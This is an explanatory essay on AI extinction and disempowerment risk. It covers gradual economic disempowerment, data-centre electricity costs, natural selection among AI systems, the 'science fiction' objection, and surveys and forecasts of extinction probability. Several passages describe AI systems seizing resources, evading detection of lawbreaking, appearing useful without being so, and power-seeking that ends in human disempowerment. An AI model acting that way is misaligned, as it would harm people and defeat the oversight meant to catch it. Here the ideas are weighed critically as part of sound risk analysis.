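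RAND's fourth item may protect people better than distance does, at least for a while. As long as an AI needs people to run power stations and chip factories, a war that destroyed society would also destroy the AI's supply of electricity and chips. In the bargaining model, this gives the AI more to lose from war, so people can hold out for a large share. But as with taxation, this protects people only until robots can do the work. An AI that planned ahead would therefore probably put off a war until then, and farsighted people would want to settle the terms well before that.

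## How people could lose their resources without a war

If enough farmers sell their fields to data centre companies, people without land may be unable to afford food, and a government that no longer needs their work or taxes may have little reason to help them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose its influence in roughly this way, without a sudden leap in AI capabilities or an AI plotting to take over. Their argument doesn't require a superintelligence or a hostile goal, so someone who rejects the first two premises of the argument about resources could still worry about this outcome.

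### Why economies and governments serve people

People steer their societies deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think people have a less visible but more important influence because economies, states and cultures can't run without them. This influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

About 60% of US national income goes to workers, and consumers do about 70% of the spending. Shops sell coffee to people because people have money, and most people have money because somebody needs their work. If AI did the work, the money would go to whoever owned the AI, or to AI systems that controlled their own money, and companies would gradually produce what those buyers wanted.

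Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI profits with "rentier states", which are funded largely by oil revenue and can more easily ignore their citizens. An autocrat also has to worry that soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd, a risk that automated forces might remove. Oil revenue doesn't always weaken democracy. Norway has a great deal of oil and is still a democracy, though it was one before it found the oil, and Norwegians still pay taxes and run the state.

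Culture is similar. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them, but if AI systems wrote and spread most ideas, such an ideology could survive without living followers.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two degrees of loss. In the milder one, people stay rich, and perhaps get richer, while their share of wealth and their influence over decisions shrink towards nothing. In the more severe one, they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks prosperous, because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials. Which one happens depends largely on wages and prices.

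### When wages fall below the price of food

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which computers can do any valuable work, given enough computing power. People would still earn wages, because computing power is scarce and each worker saves some of it. But nobody would pay a worker more than the value of the computing power needed to replace them. If replacing an accountant takes ten units of computing power, and each unit could otherwise produce $3 an hour, the accountant earns at most $30 an hour, however large the economy grows.

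Labour's share of income then falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that all existing computers together perform about 10²¹. On those figures, eight billion brains still perform far more operations than all the computers. If a computer needed as many operations as a brain to do the same work, people would provide only 1% of all computation after 23 to 30 doublings of the world's computing power, and their share of income could be at most 1%.

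Workers could earn a small share of income without being poor. If the economy were a thousand times larger than today's, 1% of it would be about 17 times what workers now earn, assuming they now earn 60% of income, as in the US. Restrepo proves that total wages can't fall below their level before such AI arrived. The argument is roughly that if they did, workers could move to a zone without AI and produce as they did before.

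Restrepo accepts that this proof fails if people and machines need the same land and energy, because the zone would have to bid against the AI economy for both. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population growth would keep most people poor. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, whose work Kulveit and colleagues discuss, consider a return to those conditions in which the growing population is AI systems, and competition with them could make basic necessities unaffordable for people.

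A simple case shows how. Suppose a hectare of farmland feeds ten people, and growing the food takes $1,000 a year for seed, fuel and machinery, plus the rent. Workers earn $3,000 a year each. Landowners let their land to whoever pays most, so farmers have to match what a solar company supplying data centres would pay. A year's food for one person then costs a tenth of the rent plus $100:

| Yearly rent per hectare | A year's food for one person | What a worker without land has left | What a worker who owns a tenth of a hectare has left |
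|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $200 | $2,800 | $2,900 |
| $10,000 | $1,100 | $1,900 | $2,900 |
| $30,000 | $3,100 | $100 short | $2,900 |
| $100,000 | $10,100 | $7,100 short | $2,900 |

Once the rent passes $29,000, the worker without land can't buy enough food, although nobody has robbed them or cut their pay. This would happen sooner if their wage also fell as computing got cheaper.

The rent could in principle go that high. Solar panels covering a hectare might average 400 kilowatts, and at four cents a kilowatt-hour the electricity would be worth about $140,000 a year. Most of that now goes toward the panels and other equipment. If robots made panels very cheaply and demand kept the price of electricity up, solar companies could offer much of that revenue as rent. But solar power would have to expand for a long time before rents rose that far, since panels on a tiny fraction of Earth's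 surface could supply all the energy people use now, and companies could start with deserts, where little food is grown.

### Data centres and electricity bills

Households and data centres already compete for electricity. PJM Interconnection runs the largest US power grid, which serves 67 million people from New Jersey to Illinois. *Data centers drive 76% surge in PJM power prices* (Marshall, 2026) reported that prices there were almost 76% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Capacity costs, the costs of keeping enough power plants available for peak times, rose almost 400%, according to *AI Buildout Drives 76% Power Bill Jump on Largest US Grid* (Energy Connects, 2026). The largest energy utility in Illinois blamed PJM's supply costs for its customers' rising bills.

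Data centres accounted for about $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion in costs from PJM's latest capacity auction, Fortune (2026) reported in July. They also accounted for 49% of the $47.2 billion from the three auctions before it, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Added $6.5 Billion to Big US Grid's Power Cost* (2026).

Data centres' measured effect on the whole price is smaller. Utility Dive (2026) reported that data centres, through the capacity market, accounted for 9% of the wholesale price from January to July, or $10.48 per megawatt-hour. If suppliers passed all of that on, a household using 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year would pay about $105 a year. After a 76% rise, the increase makes up 43% of the new price, so the 9% can account for only a fraction of the rise. The 9% excludes any effect data centres have on the price of the electricity itself and on transmission.

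The companies bidding for this electricity are run by people and buy it to serve customers. No AI system is trying to get the power for itself. PJM's prices show that demand for computing can make a necessity more expensive for households when supply responds slowly. In the latest auction, new power plants added only 525 megawatts, on a grid whose demand peaked at a record 168,200 megawatts in July. High prices give companies a reason to build more plants, which may bring prices down again. The prices are not evidence that a superintelligence would want ever more resources, or that it would leave people none.

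### Owning the land or the machines

In the last column of the table, the worker who owns a tenth of a hectare has $2,900 left at every rent, because the rent they receive rises exactly as fast as their food bill. Restrepo makes a similar point about people as a whole. Even if land and energy stay scarce, the combined income from wages and land still rises, and people own the land. Competition for land therefore mainly threatens people who own too little of it or lose what they own.

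Many people own very little. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and above 0.9 for shares in listed companies. They expect nearly all income to go to the owners of physical capital, such as computers and robots, once AI can do all essential work. They favour giving everybody a stake in that capital, or taxing it to pay everybody a basic income.

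In the worked example, a fixed payment of $1,000 a year would feed the worker without land only until the rent reached $39,000. Growiec and colleagues want a basic income to rise with the income from capital. Linking it to average prices might not be enough, because AI could make entertainment and medicine cheaper while food became more expensive. Growiec and colleagues would also stop people from selling their stake in the capital, since inequality would otherwise return. The same rule for land would protect someone who might otherwise sell their tenth of a hectare to pay a debt and go hungry ten years later. Both policies would work better with international agreement, because owners can move capital abroad more easily than workers can move.

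Ownership also has to be secure. The Cherokee had farms and a favourable US Supreme Court ruling, and still lost their land. At present, the people who enforce property rights are human and many of them own property, while governments need owners' taxes, so both have reasons to protect ownership. Kulveit and colleagues warn that large government payments to citizens could weaken this protection, because a government that supports its citizens instead of depending on their taxes gains leverage over them.

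AI systems might also come to own capital. Growiec and colleagues describe a dual economy in which AI systems and people both accumulate it. As long as the AI systems respect property rights, people keep what they have, although their share of the total shrinks. But the two economies might come into conflict over energy, land or minerals, and sufficiently capable AI might then take everything, which would make the paper's own "humble redistribution policies" irrelevant.

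People may lose power even if their property is secure. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. The aristocrats didn't starve, so this is an example of the milder kind of loss.

### Selection without a plan

The biologist who questioned Hawking in 2015 doubted that an AI would compete for resources, because natural selection hadn't shaped it to. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that it soon could. Selection doesn't require DNA, only three conditions set out by the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin:

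1. Variation: individuals differ from one another.
2. Retention: later versions resemble earlier ones.
3. Differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others.

AI systems can easily meet all three conditions for natural selection. Companies adapt them to different jobs, build new ones from old ones, and copy whatever sells. Web browsers have evolved in a similar way. Internet Explorer died out, Chrome spread, and Chrome's rivals now imitate it.

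Hendrycks calls an AI selfish if it tends to spread in ways that leave others worse off, whether or not it intends to. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI not to get caught breaking it. The second AI has more options, so it will probably earn more, and other companies will copy it. An AI that is good at gathering resources has a similar advantage, because it can pay for more copies of itself. An AI that held back would fall behind those that didn't, as in the races that make sparing people a disadvantage.

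Small advantages can add up quickly. If scrupulous AI businesses grow 20% a year and ruthless ones grow 30%, the ruthless ones can start with 1% of the market and have half of it after 57 years. At the same rates per month, it would take less than five years. Hendrycks stresses that the number of generations is what matters, and AI generations could be very short.

For now, though, people do most of the selecting among AI systems. They could favour helpful AI, just as they bred wolves into friendlier dogs. Hendrycks lists usefulness among the traits likely to spread, but he also lists the appearance of usefulness, and buyers can't always tell the two apart. An AI caught taking resources from its owner today would presumably lose customers, so the argument seems more convincing for a future in which AI systems choose and pay for other AI systems. Hendrycks accepts that unprecedented global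 coordination could prevent the competition that drives selection.

### Whether voters and owners would step in

One objection is that people would notice all this and stop it, including the owners of AI companies, who also need food and breathable air. Electricity prices have already angered voters in PJM's area. Fortune describes rules that require large new customers to secure their own supply and pay for the new power plants, and suggests that PJM's approach differs from these rules.

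Kulveit and colleagues reply that people might notice and still fail to act together. A company or country that keeps people in charge may lose to one that doesn't. Companies that profit from replacing people can also spend the profits to change laws and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

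The tobacco example also offers some hope, because many governments eventually restricted smoking. But that took decades, and voters kept their power throughout. If AI weakened voters within ten years, a similar delay could be too long. Intervention would be easiest early on, while governments still depend on taxpayers, but the harm at that stage might be an extra $105 a year on an electricity bill, and few people would reorganise an economy to avoid that.

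*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. The criticism is fair, since a society in which most people were losing their livelihoods might well have strikes, financial crashes or revolutions, any of which could halt the building of data centres. An interruption would give people time to change the rules, but if they didn't, the same incentives would remain when building resumed.

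### Extinction or disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues think gradual disempowerment could plausibly end in human extinction, because people need substantial resources to live. They quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who sees a 50% chance, on top of other risks, that people will gradually cede control of the Earth to AI and die out as a result. In the scenario Critch considers most likely, automated industries become able to sustain an economy without people, who then die from pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or all three.

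Rising prices alone probably wouldn't kill everyone. They would kill people who had no land, no other income and nobody to help them, but people who owned farmland could still eat as long as they kept it. Birth rates might fall if people couldn't afford room for children, but the population would shrink slowly. Even if every generation were half the size of the one before, it would take about 21 generations, or more than 600 years, for eight billion people to fall to a few thousand.

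Pollution is more dangerous than land purchases, because an industry that kept doubling in size could ruin a farm with its waste heat even if the owner refused to sell. People could forbid such growth as long as they could still make laws that the industry had to obey. Disempowerment would therefore probably come before extinction, and the process could stop there. Extinction would also require something like runaway heating or AI systems that stopped respecting human property.

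## Whether sounding like science fiction counts against a scenario

Reactors that overheat the planet and mirrors that leave it in the dark sound like plots from science fiction. I. J. Good expected this reaction in 1965. He called an ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need to make, then remarked that hardly anyone outside science fiction made this point and added that "it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously."

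The difficulty is knowing when. Someone who calls a scenario science fiction might mean any of these:

- Nothing like it has ever happened.
- People got the idea from novels and films.
- The story has too many details to be likely.
- Earlier predictions of doom were wrong.

### Unfamiliar and improbable

In late 1941 the US government expected Japan to attack somewhere, though not at Pearl Harbor. *Pearl Harbor* (Wohlstetter 1962) showed that American intelligence could read top-secret Japanese codes and usually predicted Japan's military deployments. But it missed the signs of this attack among others that pointed to an advance southward or into Siberia.

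In his foreword to the book, which SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) quotes at length, Thomas Schelling wrote that planners tend to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". A possibility that nobody has considered seriously looks strange, so people assume it is improbable and don't consider it seriously, without ever estimating its probability. Schelling accepted that the attack was a long shot for Japan, but so was war with the United States, and once Japan had decided on war, attacking Pearl Harbor was hardly reckless.

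The same reasoning works for parts of the argument about resources. A machine that covers the world's farmland with solar panels sounds bizarre, but less so if you assume that it exists, is trying to get more electricity and can't be stopped, so the dispute is about those assumptions.

Fearon asks how anyone can define a superintelligence if it is assumed to be something we can't yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare has become a real danger. They also see an advantage if governments dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, because a government that doesn't believe in it is less likely to start a war to stop a rival from building it.

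Schelling's warning against confusing the unfamiliar with the improbable doesn't show that an unfamiliar scenario is likely. Japan already had the ships, aircraft and torpedoes it needed to attack Pearl Harbor, whereas nobody has a superintelligence.

### Wells, Rutherford and Szilard

The usual example of science fiction coming true is the atomic bomb. H. G. Wells described a war in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*, Wells also predicted in the novel that someone would work out how to release atomic energy as early as 1933.

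In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, called hopes of getting power from atoms "the merest moonshine", according to *Nature*'s report of his talk. Soon afterwards, by his own account, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of how it might work while crossing a London street. If an atom released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could set off two more atoms, then four, then eight. After 80 doublings there would be about 10²⁴ neutrons, enough to split roughly half a kilogram of uranium.

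Rutherford's remark was more sensible than it now sounds. Backreaction (2011) explains that he was discussing reactions set off by a beam of protons from a new accelerator. Trying to get nuclear energy that way is about as efficient as making antimatter at CERN to fuel an engine.

It was also reasonable to ignore Szilard at first, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein's Nuclear Secrecy Blog. Szilard applied for a patent in 1934 without any evidence that an element would behave as he needed. One of the reactions he proposed, using beryllium, would have absorbed energy instead of releasing it, and others relied on particles that nobody had shown to exist. He did not yet know about fission, the splitting of heavy atoms such as uranium, which scientists discovered only in late 1938.

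Testing Leo Szilard's idea of a nuclear chain reaction would have been cheap. Szilard later recalled that he had wanted £2,000 to test all 92 elements one by one. The chemist Chaim Weizmann tried to raise the money for him and couldn't. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, recounts that even after the discovery of fission, Enrico Fermi's first response to the idea of a chain reaction was "Nuts!" When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said it was a remote possibility, which he put at 10%. An expert can therefore dismiss an idea while giving it a probability that most people would find alarming.

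Szilard read Wells's novel in 1932 and thought of it as fiction. He didn't get the physics from it, but he said that because of Wells he knew what a chain reaction would mean, so he kept his patent secret by assigning it to the British Admiralty. Reading fiction had let him think about the consequences of a technology before anybody knew how to build it.

One correct prediction, chosen because it came true, proves little about science fiction in general. Wells also wrote about a time machine, an invisible man, a material that blocks gravity and an invasion from Mars. Even in *The World Set Free*, the atomic war leads to a world government, which has not happened. If old novels contained 1,000 imaginary inventions and 20 of them now existed, an invention picked at random would have a 2% chance of being one of the 20.

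The case for the nuclear chain reaction rested on more than a novel. After the discovery of the neutron in 1932, a physicist could write down the steps and identify the missing one, which nobody could do for the time machine. Superintelligence seems closer to the chain reaction in this respect, since companies are trying to build it and AI can already do things that used to happen only in stories, such as helping to prove the Riemann hypothesis, as Claude did in November 2026. There has been no similar progress towards showing that a superintelligence would want the Earth's resources, or that it would take them rather than trade.

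### Ideas that people know from films

In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), Yudkowsky complained that when he brought up advanced AI, people often mentioned *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* as if they were historical cases. Screenwriters choose events that make a good story, so a film isn't evidence of what would happen. *The Terminator* is therefore no reason either to fear AI or to dismiss the danger. Films have also been made about plagues and asteroids, which are real dangers.

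Films can also mislead people about what the danger would be like, because they usually need a villain and a fight that the heroes have some chance of winning. Waste heat from a superintelligence's reactors could kill everyone without a villain or a fight that people could win.

Robot uprisings are also so common in films that they now seem silly. Yudkowsky discussed this kind of reaction in another 2007 essay, *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*. Treating absurd claims as unlikely, such as the claim that an object will fall upward, usually works. But a helium balloon does rise, and anyone who can calculate its lift should trust the calculation over the feeling of absurdity. That feeling is especially unreliable for forecasts many decades ahead, since much of what happened in the 20th century would have seemed absurd in the 19th. Yudkowsky added that, as far as anyone knows, none of it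 violated the conservation of energy, which scientists already knew about in 1850.

Critics who call a scenario absurd and believers who reply that the future is always strange both still have to look at the calculation, if there is one. Balbi and Lingam's estimate of waste heat uses well-established physics, so its weak point is its assumption about how fast industry would grow, not how odd the result sounds.

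In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, Russell cites a major report on AI's future up to 2030, which stated that, unlike in the movies, there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". He found no argument or evidence for this claim in the report. The comparison with films made it sound sensible but did not support it.

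Stories influence which dangers people discuss. Several experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that the most common ideas about AI come from science fiction authors rather than from the state of the technology. One said that the "wonderful stories" in Tegmark's and Bostrom's books make the risk easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean it is the greatest risk. That is a fair warning about the anthill and the paperclip maximiser, which are also stories.

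### Shermer and Torres

Michael Shermer, the founding publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, argued in 2017 that AI is not an existential threat. Torres (2017) quotes and answers him in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*. Shermer thought most predictions of doom relied on a false analogy between human nature and computer nature. He argued that an "evil" superintelligence would need traits such as acquisitiveness, competitiveness and vengeance. He thought the mostly male writers of AI dystopias were projecting these traits onto machines, and that no programmer would bother to include them.

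Torres replies that people who study AI safety constantly warn against attributing human psychology to machines. A heat-seeking missile can hit its target without emotions, and a bulldozer with its throttle wedged forward can wreck a city without them.

Torres is right that the argument doesn't require malice, as Hawking had already said. But Shermer's list also includes acquisitiveness, and the second premise is that a superintelligence would want ever more resources. Russell argues that a machine would develop this desire as a subgoal of any objective people gave it. Thorstad, Gallow and Grace all question that step, and their objections are more careful versions of Shermer's. The missile example doesn't address these objections, because a missile flies at its target without trying to acquire more fuel or missiles.

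Torres also compares human values to a phone number. If you dial nine of the ten digits correctly, you don't reach someone who is 90% similar to the person you wanted. Christiano and Soares disagree about whether values work this way when they discuss an AI that cares slightly about people. An analogy like this can mislead in the same way as a film, by making one outcome easy to picture.

Shermer and Torres also disagree about speed. Shermer expected people to have "time enough" to see a superintelligence coming, because most technologies improve gradually. Torres answers that AI systems, unlike cars, can design better versions of themselves. This reply has become stronger since 2017. Rendall and colleagues think this process may already be in its early stages, because AI coding agents now play a crucial role in AI engineering. Early warning would also help only if people took it seriously.

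### Detailed stories

A story becomes less likely with every detail that might be false. The probabilities in this table are invented, and each new detail has an even chance of being true if everything before it is:

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| Industrial expansion by AI kills everyone | 10% |
| It does so by blocking the sunlight | 5% |
| The collectors that block it are made from Mercury | 2.5% |
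| All of this happens within 40 years | 1.25% |

Every future that fits the last row also fits the first, so the last row can't be more probable. But it is easier to imagine, and people tend to judge a future more likely when they can easily imagine it.

In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would suspend relations that year. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though relations could also have broken down without an invasion.

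So a reader who finds the argument more convincing after hearing about Mercury has probably made a mistake. A critic who refutes one story and treats the general claim as refuted makes the opposite mistake. Armstrong and Sandberg's timetable for dismantling Mercury probably fails because the planet's surface would get too hot. That makes the last row much less likely but the first row only slightly less likely, since waste heat or the loss of farmland could still kill people.

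Some defenders avoid details by comparing humans facing a superintelligence to gorillas facing humans. This general claim covers every possible method, including ones nobody has thought of, but it leaves critics with nothing to check. A detailed scenario is useful for showing that at least one route is physically possible, as long as nobody treats it as a forecast.

### Predictions of doom that failed

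William Miller's followers in the United States expected the world to end on 22 October 1844. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Every predicted date for human extinction that has already passed was wrong.

Taking what psychologists call the "outside view" means judging a case by how similar cases turned out. A builder might estimate how long a new kitchen will take by looking at how long the last ten took, ignoring the plans. Oren Etzioni, whom Russell quotes, took this view of AI when he headed the Allen Institute for AI. He said that people have been scared at the rise of every new technology, from the mechanical loom onwards.

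The standard reply is that nobody would be alive to record a correct prediction of extinction. Survivors will always find that every such prediction failed, however well founded it was. Yudkowsky (2008) suggests that people may underestimate the risk of extinction because humanity has never experienced it. He compares this to a society that has regular small floods and assumes that floods don't get any bigger.

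No one would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so the record of such predictions can contain only failures. But this doesn't excuse most failed predictions. Billions of people would have survived the famine Paul Ehrlich predicted, so his mistake counts in full. We can also judge a prediction by the method behind it. William Miller got his date for the end of the world from the Bible, and we can judge that method without waiting for the date to pass.

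Survival may also be evidence about past dangers. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner facing a firing squad whose marksmen all miss. The prisoner wouldn't be alive to notice any other outcome, but should still suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose. Similarly, if humanity had faced 20 dangers that each had a 50% chance of killing everyone, its chance of surviving them all would have been about one in a million, so it is more reasonable to conclude that the dangers were smaller.

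A clean record is much weaker evidence about small risks. Before the Space Shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986, the shuttles had flown 24 times without losing a crew. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) reports that NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of disaster, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Even if the engineers were right, there was a 79% chance that the first 24 flights would all be safe, so the record did little to show who was right. Engineers at the company that supplied the rocket boosters had warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. The seals failed on the 25th flight, and all seven crew members died.

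The outside view also depends on which cases someone considers similar. Superintelligence could be grouped with religious prophecies, fears of new machines, engineers' warnings about their own products, or the arrival of a more capable species. The prophecies all failed, some of the engineers were right, and many species died out after humans arrived. Choosing between these groups requires examining the argument itself, which the outside view was supposed to make unnecessary. The history of false alarms is a good reason to start sceptical, but it can't show that this one is false.

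### Distraction from present harms

Some people who call extinction science fiction are mainly complaining about priorities. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which Price quotes, told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It suggested that talk of an all-powerful machine also helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation.

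Even if talking about extinction distracts people from other risks, that doesn't make extinction less likely. An approaching asteroid would still be approaching if talking about it took attention away from road accidents. But the charge of distraction matters for planning, because money and legislators' time are limited. Price accepts that people have to choose how to spend them, but thinks they should deal with both kinds of risk together, since decisions made now may limit what anyone can do about AI later.

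An experiment can partly answer whether talk of extinction distracts people. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All then rated various risks.

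In the first experiment, the items about existential threats made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and more capable of causing immediate harms, by 0.18 points. In all groups, people were more worried about immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs, than about a catastrophe.

One exception was in the second experiment, where people who had read about existential threats expected immediate harms to have a smaller impact, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. The effect didn't appear in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants.

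The experiments are good evidence that a few headlines about extinction risk don't make the public stop caring about present harms. They provide less evidence about the effect of years of such coverage, and almost none about research funders and governments, which have fixed budgets and might fund less work on biased algorithms if they funded more work on extinction risk.

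## How likely people think extinction is, and how they reach their numbers

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly agreed with him. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of human extinction within the next decade.

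Hubinger was worried about a superintelligence that arises once AI systems improve themselves. He said this self-improvement was happening faster than Anthropic had thought, and that the company doesn't yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. In the same post, which Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* quotes at length, he called the risk from present models low.

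An estimate of the chance that superintelligence kills everyone within ten years combines a forecast of when it will arrive with a judgment about what it would do. Someone who sees an 80% chance that it arrives within ten years, and a one in eight chance that it kills everyone in that time if it does arrive, would estimate 10%. Someone who agrees about the danger but sees only a 20% chance that it arrives by then would estimate 2.5%.

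Estimates from other well-known people are even harder to compare. Axios reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, has put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which needn't mean extinction. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote that the company's more senior employees tend to be more concerned. That may be because they know more, but people who already feared AI may also have been more eager to work on making it safe.

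### Surveys of AI researchers

A survey at least puts the same question to many people. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the answers of 2,778 researchers from autumn 2023, all of whom had recently published in one of six leading AI venues. Some of them answered one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed in the cause they named and in whether they set a time limit:

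| Cause named in the question | Time limit | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| "future AI advances" | 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. Between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, put the probability at 10% or more. On another question, 68% thought good outcomes from very advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them still saw at least a 5% chance of something as bad as extinction.

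The medians in the first two rows are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so it can't be more probable than disaster from AI in general, yet its median was twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, but the survey assigned them at random, so the wording probably caused the gap. Mentioning loss of control may have made the disaster easier to picture, as mentioning a Soviet invasion of Poland did for Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters.

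Grace and colleagues mention a more extreme case, in which college graduates' estimates of the risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how they were asked. The estimates were much lower when the question included examples of other unlikely events.

Only 15% of the researchers who received an invitation took part. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, explains in its *FAQ* that the invitation obscured the topic and offered payment so that people worried about AI wouldn't be more likely to reply. That seems a sensible precaution, though it can't rule out bias.

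These results are now old. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) reports that researchers surveyed in 2016 also gave 5% to an "extremely bad" outcome, and the medians for the first two questions in the table were the same in 2022 as in 2023. Such steady numbers might reflect a settled judgment, or 5% might be what people say when they think something is unlikely but can't rule it out. The same researchers were badly wrong about the speed of progress. In 2023 they expected AI to need 27 years to have an even chance of being able to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of a famous set of open problems in mathematics. Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, three years later.

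The answers depend as much on who is asked as on how the question is worded. The organisers of an event at Harvard asked their audience an adapted version of the first question, and the average answer was 50.5%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). People who go to a talk about existential risk from AI are presumably more worried than most. AI researchers aren't neutral judges either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many of them, though highly skilled in machine learning, know little about the core ideas of AI safety.

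### Forecasting tournaments and panels

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Some were experts on AI and other dangers. Knowing how AI works doesn't make someone good at predicting the future, so the tournament also included "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate predictions on other subjects. The organisers couldn't reward anyone for correctly predicting extinction, so on long-run questions they rewarded people for predicting what other skilled forecasters would say.

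The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, about an eighth as much. The tournament counted a fall in the population to below 5,000 as extinction, which is a slightly looser standard than everyone dying. The gap was proportionally smaller for a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of people within five years. The experts put the chance of that at 12%, and the superforecasters put it at 2.13%.

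A more recent panel asked about a catastrophe of that size, though not about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers answers from May and June 2026. Participants first imagined that AI progress up to 2030 would be slow, leaving AI as a capable assistant, or rapid, producing AI that can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert then gave these chances that AI would kill more than 10% of people within some five-year period:

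| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

An expert who accepted these figures and thought slow and rapid progress equally likely would put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 6%. But the catastrophe could leave more than seven billion people alive, so the same expert could consistently think extinction much less likely.

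*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…* (2025) argued that even the slow scenario in an earlier round was close to human-level AI. If so, people who expected less progress had no scenario that matched their views, and their answers might overstate how worried they were.

In the 2026 panel, superforecasters gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, while experts gave 62%. In the earlier tournament, superforecasters were less worried than experts about much larger disasters.

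### Six numbers multiplied together

People can also divide the question into steps and estimate each one. The philosopher Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, did this for an existential catastrophe by 2070 caused by AI systems that seek power. He had in mind systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy, make plans, and understand what power would do for them. Each of his probabilities assumes that the premises before it are true. The middle column of this table gives his figures, and the columns on either side are invented for comparison:

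| Premise | Lower | Carlsmith | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 55% | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Some seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 30% | 40% | 55% |
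| That is an existential catastrophe | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| **All six** | **1.6%** | **5.1%** | **16%** |

Carlsmith's result comes from multiplying his six figures:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

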